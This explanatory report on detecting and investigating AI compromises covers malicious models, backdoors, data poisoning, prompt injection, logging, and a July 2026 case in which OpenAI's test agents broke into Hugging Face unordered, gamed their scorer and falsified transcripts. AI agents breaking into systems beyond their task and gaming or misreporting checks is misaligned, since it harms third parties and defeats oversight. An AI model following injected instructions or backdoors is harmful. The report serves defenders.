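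Addresses go out of date sooner and are less specific. Krawczyk and colleagues also reproduce a table from the security company NSFOCUS, which examined nine malicious models uploaded by one Hugging Face user, along with four related addresses. The last recorded attacks from two of the addresses were in 2019 and 2022. The other two had no recorded attacks and belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea. They may have been hijacked machines, or researchers may have been testing Hugging Face's defences. An agency that blocked them might also have cut off legitimate scientists.

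*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a case from March 2026 with several indicators of different quality. A model on Hugging Face opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners had caught it. The attacker's server was on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon acted against it after Ali and Case reported it. A connection to its address in logs from late March would be serious, but a recent one would mean little because the address may since have passed to another Amazon customer. The file's size was another indicator, since it was supposed to hold a language model of about 300 megabytes but took up only 10 kilobytes. Any agency can check for that mismatch without having seen the file before, and an attacker can remove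 it only by padding the file or including a real model.

### Scanners for malicious files

A scanner can look for malicious code that nobody has reported yet. Most scanners are static, which means that they read the file without loading it and search for risky commands. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which loads and runs each model in isolation and records what it asks the operating system to do. They compared it with four static scanners, using a published test set and the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face:

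| Scanner | Found, of 41 malicious models on Hugging Face | Found, of 84 malicious test files | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield selected the 41 models, so its perfect score on them is not evidence of its accuracy. Its 37 misses in the test set are less serious than they look, because the planted code in 23 of those files ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message, and several others could not run in the test environment. However, attackers can avoid detection in the same way by writing code that does nothing until a certain date or input. Static scanners can catch code that never runs during a test, so Ali and Case recommend using them alongside scanners like ModelShield.

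The safety labels that users see can mislead in both directions. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face marked some harmless models "Unsafe" because they used a feature that can carry code, and marked two malicious files "Safe" when none of its scanners could read their format. Before relying on a clean result, an agency should ask which scanners examined the file and whether they support its format.

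### Exact and similarity hashing

The hashes in these lists are cryptographic. *SIREN* (2025) explains that such a hash changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. This is meant to let people detect any tampering, but it also means that the hashes of two almost identical files are no more alike than those of two unrelated files.

Developers often alter models. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can adjust most of the weights by small amounts. Compression to lower precision stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper machines. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model may give nearly the same answers, but its file has a different size and different contents throughout, so its hash is unrelated to the original's.

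The hash of a compromised model file won't match fine-tuned or compressed copies of the model. This matters more for backdoors, which can survive in those copies, than for malicious code. If a developer loads a malicious pickle and saves the weights in a new file, the new file usually won't contain the attacker's command, though the command will already have run once.

Similarity hashing is designed to give similar files similar hashes. One well-known program, ssdeep, cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on the file's contents, hashes each piece and joins the results into a string. It then compares the strings of two files and gives a score from 0 (nothing in common) to 100 (effectively identical). This helps to recognise a malicious program after an attacker has changed a few lines. It is unlikely to help with fine-tuned models because, according to *Fuzzy Hashing as Perturbation-Consistent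 Adversarial Kernel Embedding* (2018), the score drops to zero once more than about 70 bytes have changed.

Krawczyk and colleagues propose other methods, some of which come from the study of malicious software. Another, deep hashing, would extract features such as patterns in the weights, the model's architecture or its tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model processes) and turn them into a string of ones and zeros. The number of positions at which two strings differ would show how different the two models are. Krawczyk and colleagues have not tried any of these methods on malicious models, and they leave the design and testing of AI indicators to future work.

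Other researchers have tested similarity hashes on models, but mainly to catch people who copy them. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, describes such hashes for image-recognition networks. The hashes stay similar when someone prunes a model (deletes its less important weights), but differ between independently trained models. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) continues this work on the same kind of network.

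A hash that identifies copies of a model well may be poor at detecting backdoors, because it is designed to ignore small changes such as fine-tuning, which is one way to plant a backdoor. The hash of a backdoored model would then probably match the clean model from which the attacker started, along with thousands of harmless relatives. At best, a match would show that two models have a common ancestor. Investigators who already knew that the ancestor was compromised could use matches to find its descendants under other names, but matches would not help them discover the first compromised model.

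### Altered weights, tokenizers and settings

Exact hashes are more useful for checking an agency's own files. When the office installs a model, it can record the hash of every file and recompute the hashes each night. A different hash means the file has changed, but the cause may be an administrator's update rather than an attack, so the office also needs a record of authorised changes. The recorded hashes stay valid until the next authorised change.

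The check should cover the small files as well as the weights. A tokenizer includes a table that turns the model's output back into words. Someone who edited the table could make "denied" come out as "approved" without changing the weights. A settings file might contain the assistant's standing instructions or the list of tools it may use. These files are often plain text, so staff can see what changed, whereas comparing two sets of weights shows only billions of slightly different numbers. One of the hashing methods in the 2023 survey divides the weights into blocks and hashes each block separately, which shows where the tampering took place but not what it does.

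These indicators are useful only to organisations that run the same release. The developer of a public model can help by publishing the correct hashes. An agency that uses a commercial model over the internet never sees the files, so it has to trust the vendor to check them.

### Poisoned training data

Altered training data is harder to find because an attacker needs so little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred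 randomly chosen word fragments.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about one word fragment in 620,000. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be hard for a large model.

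A backdoor that only makes a model produce gibberish is less serious than one that enables theft, and the number of poisoned examples needed may not stay at 250 for much larger models or subtler attacks. However, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when they made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

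An investigator with access to the training data could look for a strange phrase that recurs in otherwise unrelated documents, or for many documents from one suspicious website. Hashing the documents would help little, because each contains different text. The trigger phrase and the website are more worth sharing. They prove that someone tried to poison the data, but not that the attempt worked on a particular model, as the failure with 100 documents shows. Both stay relevant as long as people train on copies of the dataset, but the attacker can easily pick a new phrase for the next attempt. An agency that bought its model usually cannot search the training data.

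### Why backdoors leave few portable traces

A backdoored model contains no malicious file to hash, and it contacts no suspicious address unless someone has given it tools. It also passes ordinary tests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored agents that leaked data through their tools. The backdoor worked on more than 94% of requests containing the trigger, yet the agents' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

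The best indicator would be the trigger. If investigators found that the benefits assistant approved any claim containing a certain phrase, every other office using a version of that model could test the phrase in an afternoon. The phrase might also work on fine-tuned copies. But not all triggers are phrases. *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and an agency can't search for any of these as text. Other backdoors need several words to appear together.

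A phrase that triggers a backdoor is an imprecise indicator of compromise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger, or corrupted versions of it, often activate the backdoor too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words could also set off the harmful behaviour. This helps a scanner, which only has to get close to the real trigger, but an agency that blocks only the exact phrase in incoming letters can miss variants that still work.

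Finding a trigger that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ran a program on backdoors called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural" trojans, which models acquire by learning false shortcuts. For example, an image model that has always seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Attackers may be able to exploit such a weakness just like a deliberate backdoor, and scanners may report it as one. An agency would want to fix it either way, but only a deliberate backdoor is a compromise.

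### How well backdoor scanners work

Microsoft's scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate turns of a conversation, to make it repeat parts of its training data. Backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples, sometimes with the trigger included. The scanner picks out suspicious phrases and tests each for signs of a trigger. One sign is that the model attends to the phrase almost regardless of the text around it, and another is that the model's output becomes much more predictable. The scanner then returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

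*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These are good results for a tool that is not given the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. But with only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as in the acceptance test for the repaired assistant.

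Backdoors with varied outputs are harder to find. When the harmful behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor that responded to users obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested whether a model leaks its poisoned data and did not run Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that topic-based triggers may not leak often enough to find.

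The scanner needs the model's weights, so an agency can't use it on a commercial model that runs on the vendor's servers. It also has to run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require running the model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of the suspect, then measures how strongly the difference responds to each word fragment in the vocabulary, compared with the differences for a few clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 fragments.

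Khilar's method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models at first, and none after a correction for how much each model had changed overall. The models were small, with well under a billion weights. The method failed completely against an attacker who knew about it and trained the model to keep the telltale measurement low, and that attacker's backdoor still worked every time.

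Results from the TrojAI program, which covered image models and other systems as well as language models, were less encouraging. Reese and colleagues report that methods based on weights are fast but much less effective on large models. Methods that search for the trigger did better but need far more computing. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. Microsoft's results, published less than two weeks later, do not overturn that judgment, because the models it tested had at most 14 billion weights and its researchers had planted the backdoors themselves.

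Detection is easier while a model is running, especially if defenders already know the trigger. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity, using examples with and without the trigger. They measured how often a detector ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.94, but it fell to 0.87 for backdoors whose harmful text could appear anywhere after the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports about 0.99 for a simple trigger in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. These scores don't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise in daily use.

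### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an excellent scanner produces mostly false alarms if nearly everything it scans is harmless. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 public models are malicious, and that a scanner catches 99% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

True alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. An analyst who needs an hour for each would spend about six months checking them all and would find 10 malicious models. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner would have to flag only about one harmless model in 10,000.

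The example is close to reality. Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models and got 565 alarms. They checked these by hand and confirmed eight malicious models, so 1.4% of the alarms were real. The static scanners wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless models. Malicious models were about eight times as common as in the example, so the share of real alarms was slightly higher. ModelShield found five of the eight malicious models.

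This makes the figures for new scanners less impressive. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 1.2%, about the same as in the example. Researchers have tested backdoor scanners on sets of only six or 13 clean models, too few to show whether a scan of a public website would produce a hundred false alarms or twenty thousand.

Running a second scanner on every flagged model would help if the two scanners made different mistakes. If the second had the same error rates as the first, about 10 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. Two scanners of the same kind may not give this benefit. ModelScan and PickleScan wrongly flagged the same 16 files in the test set because both flag a command that harmless models routinely use. A static scanner followed by one that runs the model should do better.

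An agency can also scan fewer models. If the benefits department checks only the 50 models it wants to use, a scanner with a 1% error rate will probably raise one false alarm or none. Any alarm would still probably be false, but staff would have time to investigate it properly.

### Injected prompts and poisoned documents

The obvious indicator in the letter is the hidden instruction itself. The office can find it only if it stores the text that the assistant received, since a scan of the paper letter may not show white type. That text proves that someone tried to manipulate the assistant, but the office needs the matching email in its outgoing mail to prove that the attempt succeeded. This is one reason to preserve both records early.

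The email address that a malicious instruction sends files to is a more useful indicator to share than the instruction's wording. An attacker can reword the instruction for each letter, or have a model do it, and another office that searched for the original sentence would find nothing. The address is specific, and any office can search its mail logs for it. The attacker must control a working account to receive the files, so the address remains a valid indicator until the attacker switches to another account.

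A poisoned document in the assistant's reference library lasts longer. If an attacker adds a false guidance note to the collection where the assistant looks up benefit rules, the note can affect every case in which the assistant retrieves it. Other offices may hold the identical file, so an exact hash works well as an indicator, at least until someone edits the note or converts it to another format.

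Agencies might instead pool thousands of known injections and train a filter to recognise similar ones. The public collections vary widely in quality. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the security company HiddenLayer recommended four sets, advised caution with two and advised against five. One of the rejected sets has 602,000 entries but no labels showing which are attacks. Another has inconsistent labels, and a filter trained on it could learn to block ordinary letters.

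### Query patterns and tool calls

Copying a model by questioning it takes a great many questions, so the company that runs the model can check its logs for an account that sends far more requests than others, covers subjects systematically or repeats one question with tiny changes. Such a pattern proves very little by itself, because the benefits office would produce the same one if it ran the 5,800 trials needed for a strict acceptance test. A patient thief can also spread the questions over many accounts. A description of the questioning method could help other companies for much longer than the account names and network addresses, which may be useless within days.

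Unexpected tool calls are probably the most valuable indicator for an agent. The office can log every call, including the details the model supplied and the document it had just read. If the assistant normally writes to one claimant at a time, an email sending ten people's files to an unknown address stands out. The cause might be a hidden instruction, a backdoor or a plain mistake, so the log proves that something went wrong but not that an attacker was responsible.

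A conventional search would miss the event, because the assistant used its own account and the office's own mail server, and no malicious program was present. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems escaping human control, points out that when an AI misuses legitimate tools, a system that looks for indicators of compromise finds only normal files. The paper recommends indicators of behaviour instead, which track unusual patterns of action.

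Such a rule stays valid as long as the assistant's duties stay the same. It does not transfer directly to other offices, where an assistant might send ten files to a new address every morning as part of its normal work. The benefits office can share a general description of the event, but others have to turn it into rules for their own systems.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a common vocabulary for such descriptions, called ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on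 conventional systems.

In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. A project with companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which finished with the April 2026 updates, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, many of them on agents. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and labels techniques by how much evidence supports them, so that an agency can tell an attack that has worked only in a laboratory from one with stronger evidence. ATT&CK is also starting to cover AI. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the October 13, 2026 version added AI-related techniques to its main catalogue.

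A description of behaviour can stay useful longer than any single indicator. In the case of the hidden-instruction letter, the attacker can change the wording, the colour of the type and the receiving address at will, but cannot easily do without a document that the assistant will read and a tool that will send data out. A description of the attack in those terms still applies to the next letter, and to an attack on another agency's assistant through a web page.

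Ali and Case have the best evidence that this works, though for malicious files and not for prompts. They collected 29 published tricks for getting malicious models past scanners. Some replace a forbidden command with an equivalent one, and others repackage the file in an unusual format. None of the four static scanners caught all 29, but ModelShield did, because the tricks change how the malicious code arrives and not what it does once it runs. Its 195 patterns, which Ali and Case linked to ATT&CK techniques, describe sequences of actions. In one, the model opens a file of login keys, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data there. To avoid false alarms, ModelShield can check that the amount sent roughly matches the amount read.

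ATLAS does not supply rules this precise. An entry on prompt injection describes the kind of attack to expect, but an agency's staff still have to decide what it would look like in their own logs, and whether they log enough to see it. The benefits office might set an alarm for whenever the assistant reads an outside document and then sends more than one person's records to a new address. This alarm would catch the letter however it was worded, but it would also go off whenever a lawyer took on two claimants at once.

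## Investigating a suspected compromise

When the alarm on the benefits assistant goes off, the office has to find out whether ten people's files went to a lawyer or a thief. Staff first contain the system without destroying evidence, and save any evidence that will soon disappear. They then establish how an attacker got in and how far the intrusion reached, decide whether anyone altered the model, and restore the system from a copy they trust. Conventional investigations follow much the same order, but AI systems are harder to investigate because much of the evidence is text that exists only while the model is working, and because nobody can check the weights by reading them.

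### Forensic triage

Directive 26-04 requires forensic triage, a quick check for intruders, for the most dangerous flaws in the KEV catalog. CISA explained why in a press release quoted in The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor."

In one intrusion that CISA investigated, attackers exploited a flaw in GeoServer, a program that publishes maps, then moved to a web server and a database server. On each machine they uploaded, or tried to upload, web shells (small programs that let an outsider run commands through a web page) and scripts to maintain their access. Patching GeoServer would not have removed the attackers from the other two servers. Similarly, an intruder in Langflow could have rewritten an agent's standing instructions, and an upgrade would probably keep the rewritten version.

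CISA's guidance on triage sets out a schedule, which Inside Privacy summarises:

| Hours after CISA lists the flaw | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw requires triage, call in the response team, and set up communications that do not rely on the suspect network |
| 2–24 | Save data that would disappear if the machine lost power, collect the other evidence, then install critical patches |
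| 6–24 | Begin containing the affected systems |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other machines, ways of getting back in, and stolen data |
| 48–72 | Write a report with a timeline, findings and recommended next steps |

Triage is compulsory, but the hours in this schedule are recommended. Agencies following the schedule collect evidence before they patch a system and can analyse it afterwards. The Record, however, reported that agencies must find out how an attacker compromised a system before they patch it.

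IANS's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) criticised the directive as vague on what counts as triage, and expected agencies to mostly search their logs for known indicators of compromise. Such a search would be a weak check on an AI gateway, where an intruder with a stolen key looks like an ordinary user. CISA's Chris Butera told reporters that triage would be new to some agencies and that CISA could help with the analysis, though its own staff has shrunk.

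The directive requires triage only for vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, which lists no model-level flaws. It therefore does not require triage for the hidden instruction in the claimant's letter, and the office has to decide for itself whether to investigate.

### Containing the system and preserving evidence

Switching off a misbehaving assistant may destroy the best evidence. CISA and its partners have warned, according to TechTarget, that hasty repairs can erase a machine's memory and alert the attacker, who may then hide the traces or do more damage. An agent's working memory may also contain the text it was processing when it went wrong.

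But the office can't let the assistant send more files. A sensible middle course is to block its outgoing messages at the mail server and suspend its database account, but leave the assistant running so that staff can copy the machine's memory and disk before they stop it. They should also turn off any automatic deletion of old conversations and ask the model's vendor to keep its own records, which the vendor may otherwise delete on a fixed schedule.

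Ordinary logs would show that the assistant's account connected to the mail server at 10:42. To explain why, investigators need other records:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Is the model under test the one that misbehaved? |
| System prompt (the office's standing instructions) | Did someone change the instructions, or did they permit the action? |
| Retrieved documents, in full | Did the instruction come from the letter or from the reference library? |
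| Conversation memory and every change to it | Did an earlier letter plant the instruction? |
| Tool calls, with the details supplied and the responses | What did the assistant send, and to whom? |
| Permissions, and the account used for each call | What else could the assistant have reached, and on whose authority? |
| Sampling settings | How much did chance affect the output? |

The office needs a copy of each retrieved document's text as the model received it, because a link may lead to a version that someone has since edited.

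### The proposed fields for compromised agents

The most detailed list of such records is in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on incident reports for agents. Its two editors compared agents with other AI systems and combined advice from 23 experts from universities and industry. Each expert contributed on particular subjects and did not necessarily endorse the rest. The report form is a considered proposal, but the paper does not describe a trial of it on a real incident.

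The form has 17 fields in three groups:

- **The agent and its path.** Message histories, reasoning text, the origin of outside data, everything read and written, and the agent's autonomy, both as designed and as exercised.
- **Its capabilities.** Trust boundaries, available tools, the tools actually used, effects on the operating system, the agent's identity, the chain of delegation, and authentication tokens.
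- **Its components.** The agents in the design, the agents that actually took part, the protocols that coordinated them, and all messages between them.

Several fields record both what the design allowed and what happened, because the two can differ. For example, the benefits assistant may have been allowed to send email only after a clerk approved it, while in practice the clerk approved everything. A report that described only the design would make the human check look much stronger than it was.

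The form has no separate fields for the model's version or sampling settings, so an agency would have to add them. In the field for authentication tokens, investigators should, where possible, record which token the agent used without storing the token itself, because a file of working tokens would be a target for attackers.

Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may tamper with its own logs. They recommend keeping the agent's full input in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. In practice, the office should have the mail server and the database keep their own records of what the assistant did, in a place that the assistant cannot access.

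### What the federal logging memorandum covers

An agency can preserve only what it has recorded. OMB's Memorandum M-26-14, published on May 22, 2026, sets the logging rules for civilian agencies. It replaced M-21-31, a 2021 memorandum that followed the SolarWinds intrusions, in which attackers entered federal networks through a software update. The new rules do not apply to national security systems or to certain other defence and intelligence systems (Security Boulevard, *Knowing What You Know*, 2026).

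OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) describes an "adaptive framework" meant to limit red tape and cost. Agencies must give priority to monitoring events continuously and to supporting threat hunting, investigation, response and forensics. According to Federal News Network (2026), each agency's chief information security officer must send CISA and OMB an updated logging plan built around these objectives.

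PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, reports that logs must capture users' identities, network traffic, changes to privileges and infrastructure, and methods of attack. Agencies must keep the logs searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve. The memorandum also covers systems that other companies run for agencies, and it uses a five-level scale to track progress.

These categories would cover the benefits assistant's account, its connection to the mail server and any change in its permissions. They might cover its tool calls. But a system prompt, a retrieved letter and a sampling setting do not clearly fit any of them, so an agency could have good conventional logs and still not know what input its model had received. The investigation objective gives a security officer a good reason to include these records in the logging plan. The agency mostly decides this for itself,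 and the drawback is that the records would contain claimants' private letters.

Keeping logs for twelve months may also be too short, because an attacker could plant a false note in an agent's memory and wait. Pustozerova and colleagues raise this problem with the European Union's six-month minimum, which may run out before anyone notices a compromise that was built up gradually.

### Reconstructing what the agent did

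Investigators next have to establish how the attacker got in and everything the attacker reached. Even in a conventional network, no single log is likely to show this. CISA (2024) described an exercise in which its own team broke into a civilian agency and went unnoticed throughout the first phase. The agency understood the full extent of the break-in only after combining records from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins.

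With the benefits assistant, staff can trace the suspicious email back to the tool call that sent it, the text the model had just read, and the source of that text. They then look for every other case in which the assistant read the same letter or library document. They also have to check the accounts the assistant could use, because the attacker may have obtained a password as well as the files.

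An AI agent's actions are usually harder to retrace than an ordinary program's. An ordinary program's code determines what it will do with a given input, so an engineer who has both can often run it again and watch. An agent chooses its steps as it goes. It may read a document, write a note to itself, call a tool, and choose the next tool based on the reply. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the combination of tools, data and other agents involved may never have existed during testing. Each component may work as intended, and the harm may come only from their interaction. If the components run on several machines with slightly different clocks, investigators may not even know which event came first.

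Some logs also record events at too low a level. If an agent uses a web browser, the log may show only that the agent clicked on a certain part of a page, when the investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve".

Replaying the letter through the assistant is worth trying, but it may not reproduce the event. At each step a language model gives every possible next word fragment a probability, and the serving software usually picks one partly at random. Suppose the letter makes the assistant obey 6% of the time. The chance that ten replays all look innocent is then

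0.94^10 ≈ 54%

Turning down the randomness does not fully solve this, since small differences in how the servers round numbers can still change an answer. The vendor may also have updated the model, a clerk may have corrected the library document, the assistant's memory may have new entries, or a database may return different files than it did a few days earlier.

If the model sends the email again in a replay, that is good evidence that the letter could have caused the original email, but a few failed replays are little evidence that it couldn't. Staff should run replays on an isolated copy connected to a dummy mail server, because a replay could otherwise send the files again. The original record is better evidence than any replay, so it is very important to save the model's input at the time.

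### Checking the model and restoring the system

If the office runs its own copy of the model, it can compare the files' current hashes with those it recorded at installation to see whether anyone has changed them. This check will not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the office downloaded it. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the office has to ask the vendor whether the files have changed.

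An attacker who manipulated the model with a persuasive letter did not need to change its weights. Replacing the model would then waste time and might leave the cause in place, because the new copy would read the same poisoned document or false note in its memory. The office also has to restore the memory, the reference library and the system prompt from copies made before the attacker's first known entry. This will remove some genuine notes, but staff can read them and add them back because they are text.

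The order of work matters here, as it does on a conventional network. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* tells the worst-affected organisations to follow its steps in sequence, including rebuilding devices, and then to check that the eviction worked. If the office restored the assistant before replacing the stolen passwords, the attacker could use them to return.

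### Three kinds of incident

Incident forms often have one box for AI, which can hide who did what. An attacker may compromise an AI system, an attacker may use AI as a tool against something else, or an agent may act without permission when no attacker is involved. The investigation differs in each case:

| | Attacker compromises an AI system | Attacker uses AI as a tool | Agent acts without permission |
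|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A letter makes the benefits assistant send out files | An attacker's AI agents break into university computers | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| Who chose to attack | A person | A person | The agent |
| Where to look for the cause | The agent's inputs, memory and files | The victim's ordinary software and accounts | The agent's task, training and safeguards |
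| What stops a repeat | Removing the tampering and limiting the agent | Evicting the intruder and fixing the flaw | Confining the agent and retraining or retiring the model |

An incident can belong in more than one column, so a form should let the agency choose more than one answer. For example, the attacker's agents broke into East Asian universities through MONAI Label, which is itself AI software.

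Pustozerova and colleagues explain part of the confusion with a distinction between security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety, which protects outsiders from the system. Conventional security reports assume that an attacker exploits a weakness and the system's operator is the victim. The researchers designed their report fields for that situation, though they suggest that the description of the agent could also help when the agent itself caused the harm.

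An attack and a mistake by the AI system can look identical at the start of an investigation. If the benefits assistant emails ten files to a stranger, staff can look for an instruction to send them in text that came from outside. Finding one suggests an attack. If they find none, the assistant may have made a mistake, or the instruction may not have been recorded.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

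In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous AI system. The company had not identified the model, but thought it could be either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. Given the evidence it had, the company reasonably treated the case as an attacker using AI, and reported it to law enforcement.

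Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' actions failed, so the investigators had to pick out the few that succeeded. They used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's attack data from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to a downloadable model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident, and a federal agency that cannot send sensitive logs to an outside company has even more reason to do so.

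Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

On July 17, OpenAI did not yet know that it was involved and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate its own research systems. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The same outside account appeared in both companies' investigations. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

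OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On June 27, responders traced an alert to agents in a security test that were using a shared software server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of that server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials, and OpenAI later rebuilt it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild also wiped the message board, whose significance the response leaders had not understood. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had a new board. The responders had handled the compromised server competently, but the agents that caused the compromise were still running.

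METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of why the agents acted as they did. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They had over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

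METR found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could break into software, but had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents tried to find a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's own account puts more weight on the search for solutions. In both accounts, no person chose Hugging Face as a target, and some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

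The evidence has limits. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agents had made small falsifications, wrongly believing that the scorer would read them. There was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information, although METR said it knew of no important redactions beyond those it had noted. But the main finding, that the agents coordinated an attack nobody had ordered, does not depend on a few altered transcripts, and Hugging Face's separate records confirm that the break-in happened.

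A conventional incident form would cover Hugging Face's side well enough. An intruder had entered its systems without authority and taken data, which would be an incident under the federal definition whatever the intruder's motives. The field for the attacker would be harder to complete, because OpenAI ran the agents but did not direct them, and it was also a victim, since they broke into its research systems too. The field for the weakness would be just as hard, because the agents exploited ordinary flaws in other software and no outsider had tampered with the models.

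Messages between agents could also mislead an investigator. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another agent in the same test wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. To an investigator who had only the first agent's records, that message would look like prompt injection by an attacker.

Restoring from a trusted copy, the usual last step, would not have helped with the models. The behaviour came at least partly from training, so a clean copy of the same weights would probably behave the same way. OpenAI instead locked up the weights of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, and stopped all training and use of it on July 25. The company had reported the model family shut down by July 23, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version.

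OpenAI called the episode the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". That description fits better than either kind of attack by a person, and incident forms should include it as an option. The simplest change would be to record the harm separately from the cause, so that a victim like Hugging Face could report the break-in at once and add the cause when it was known.

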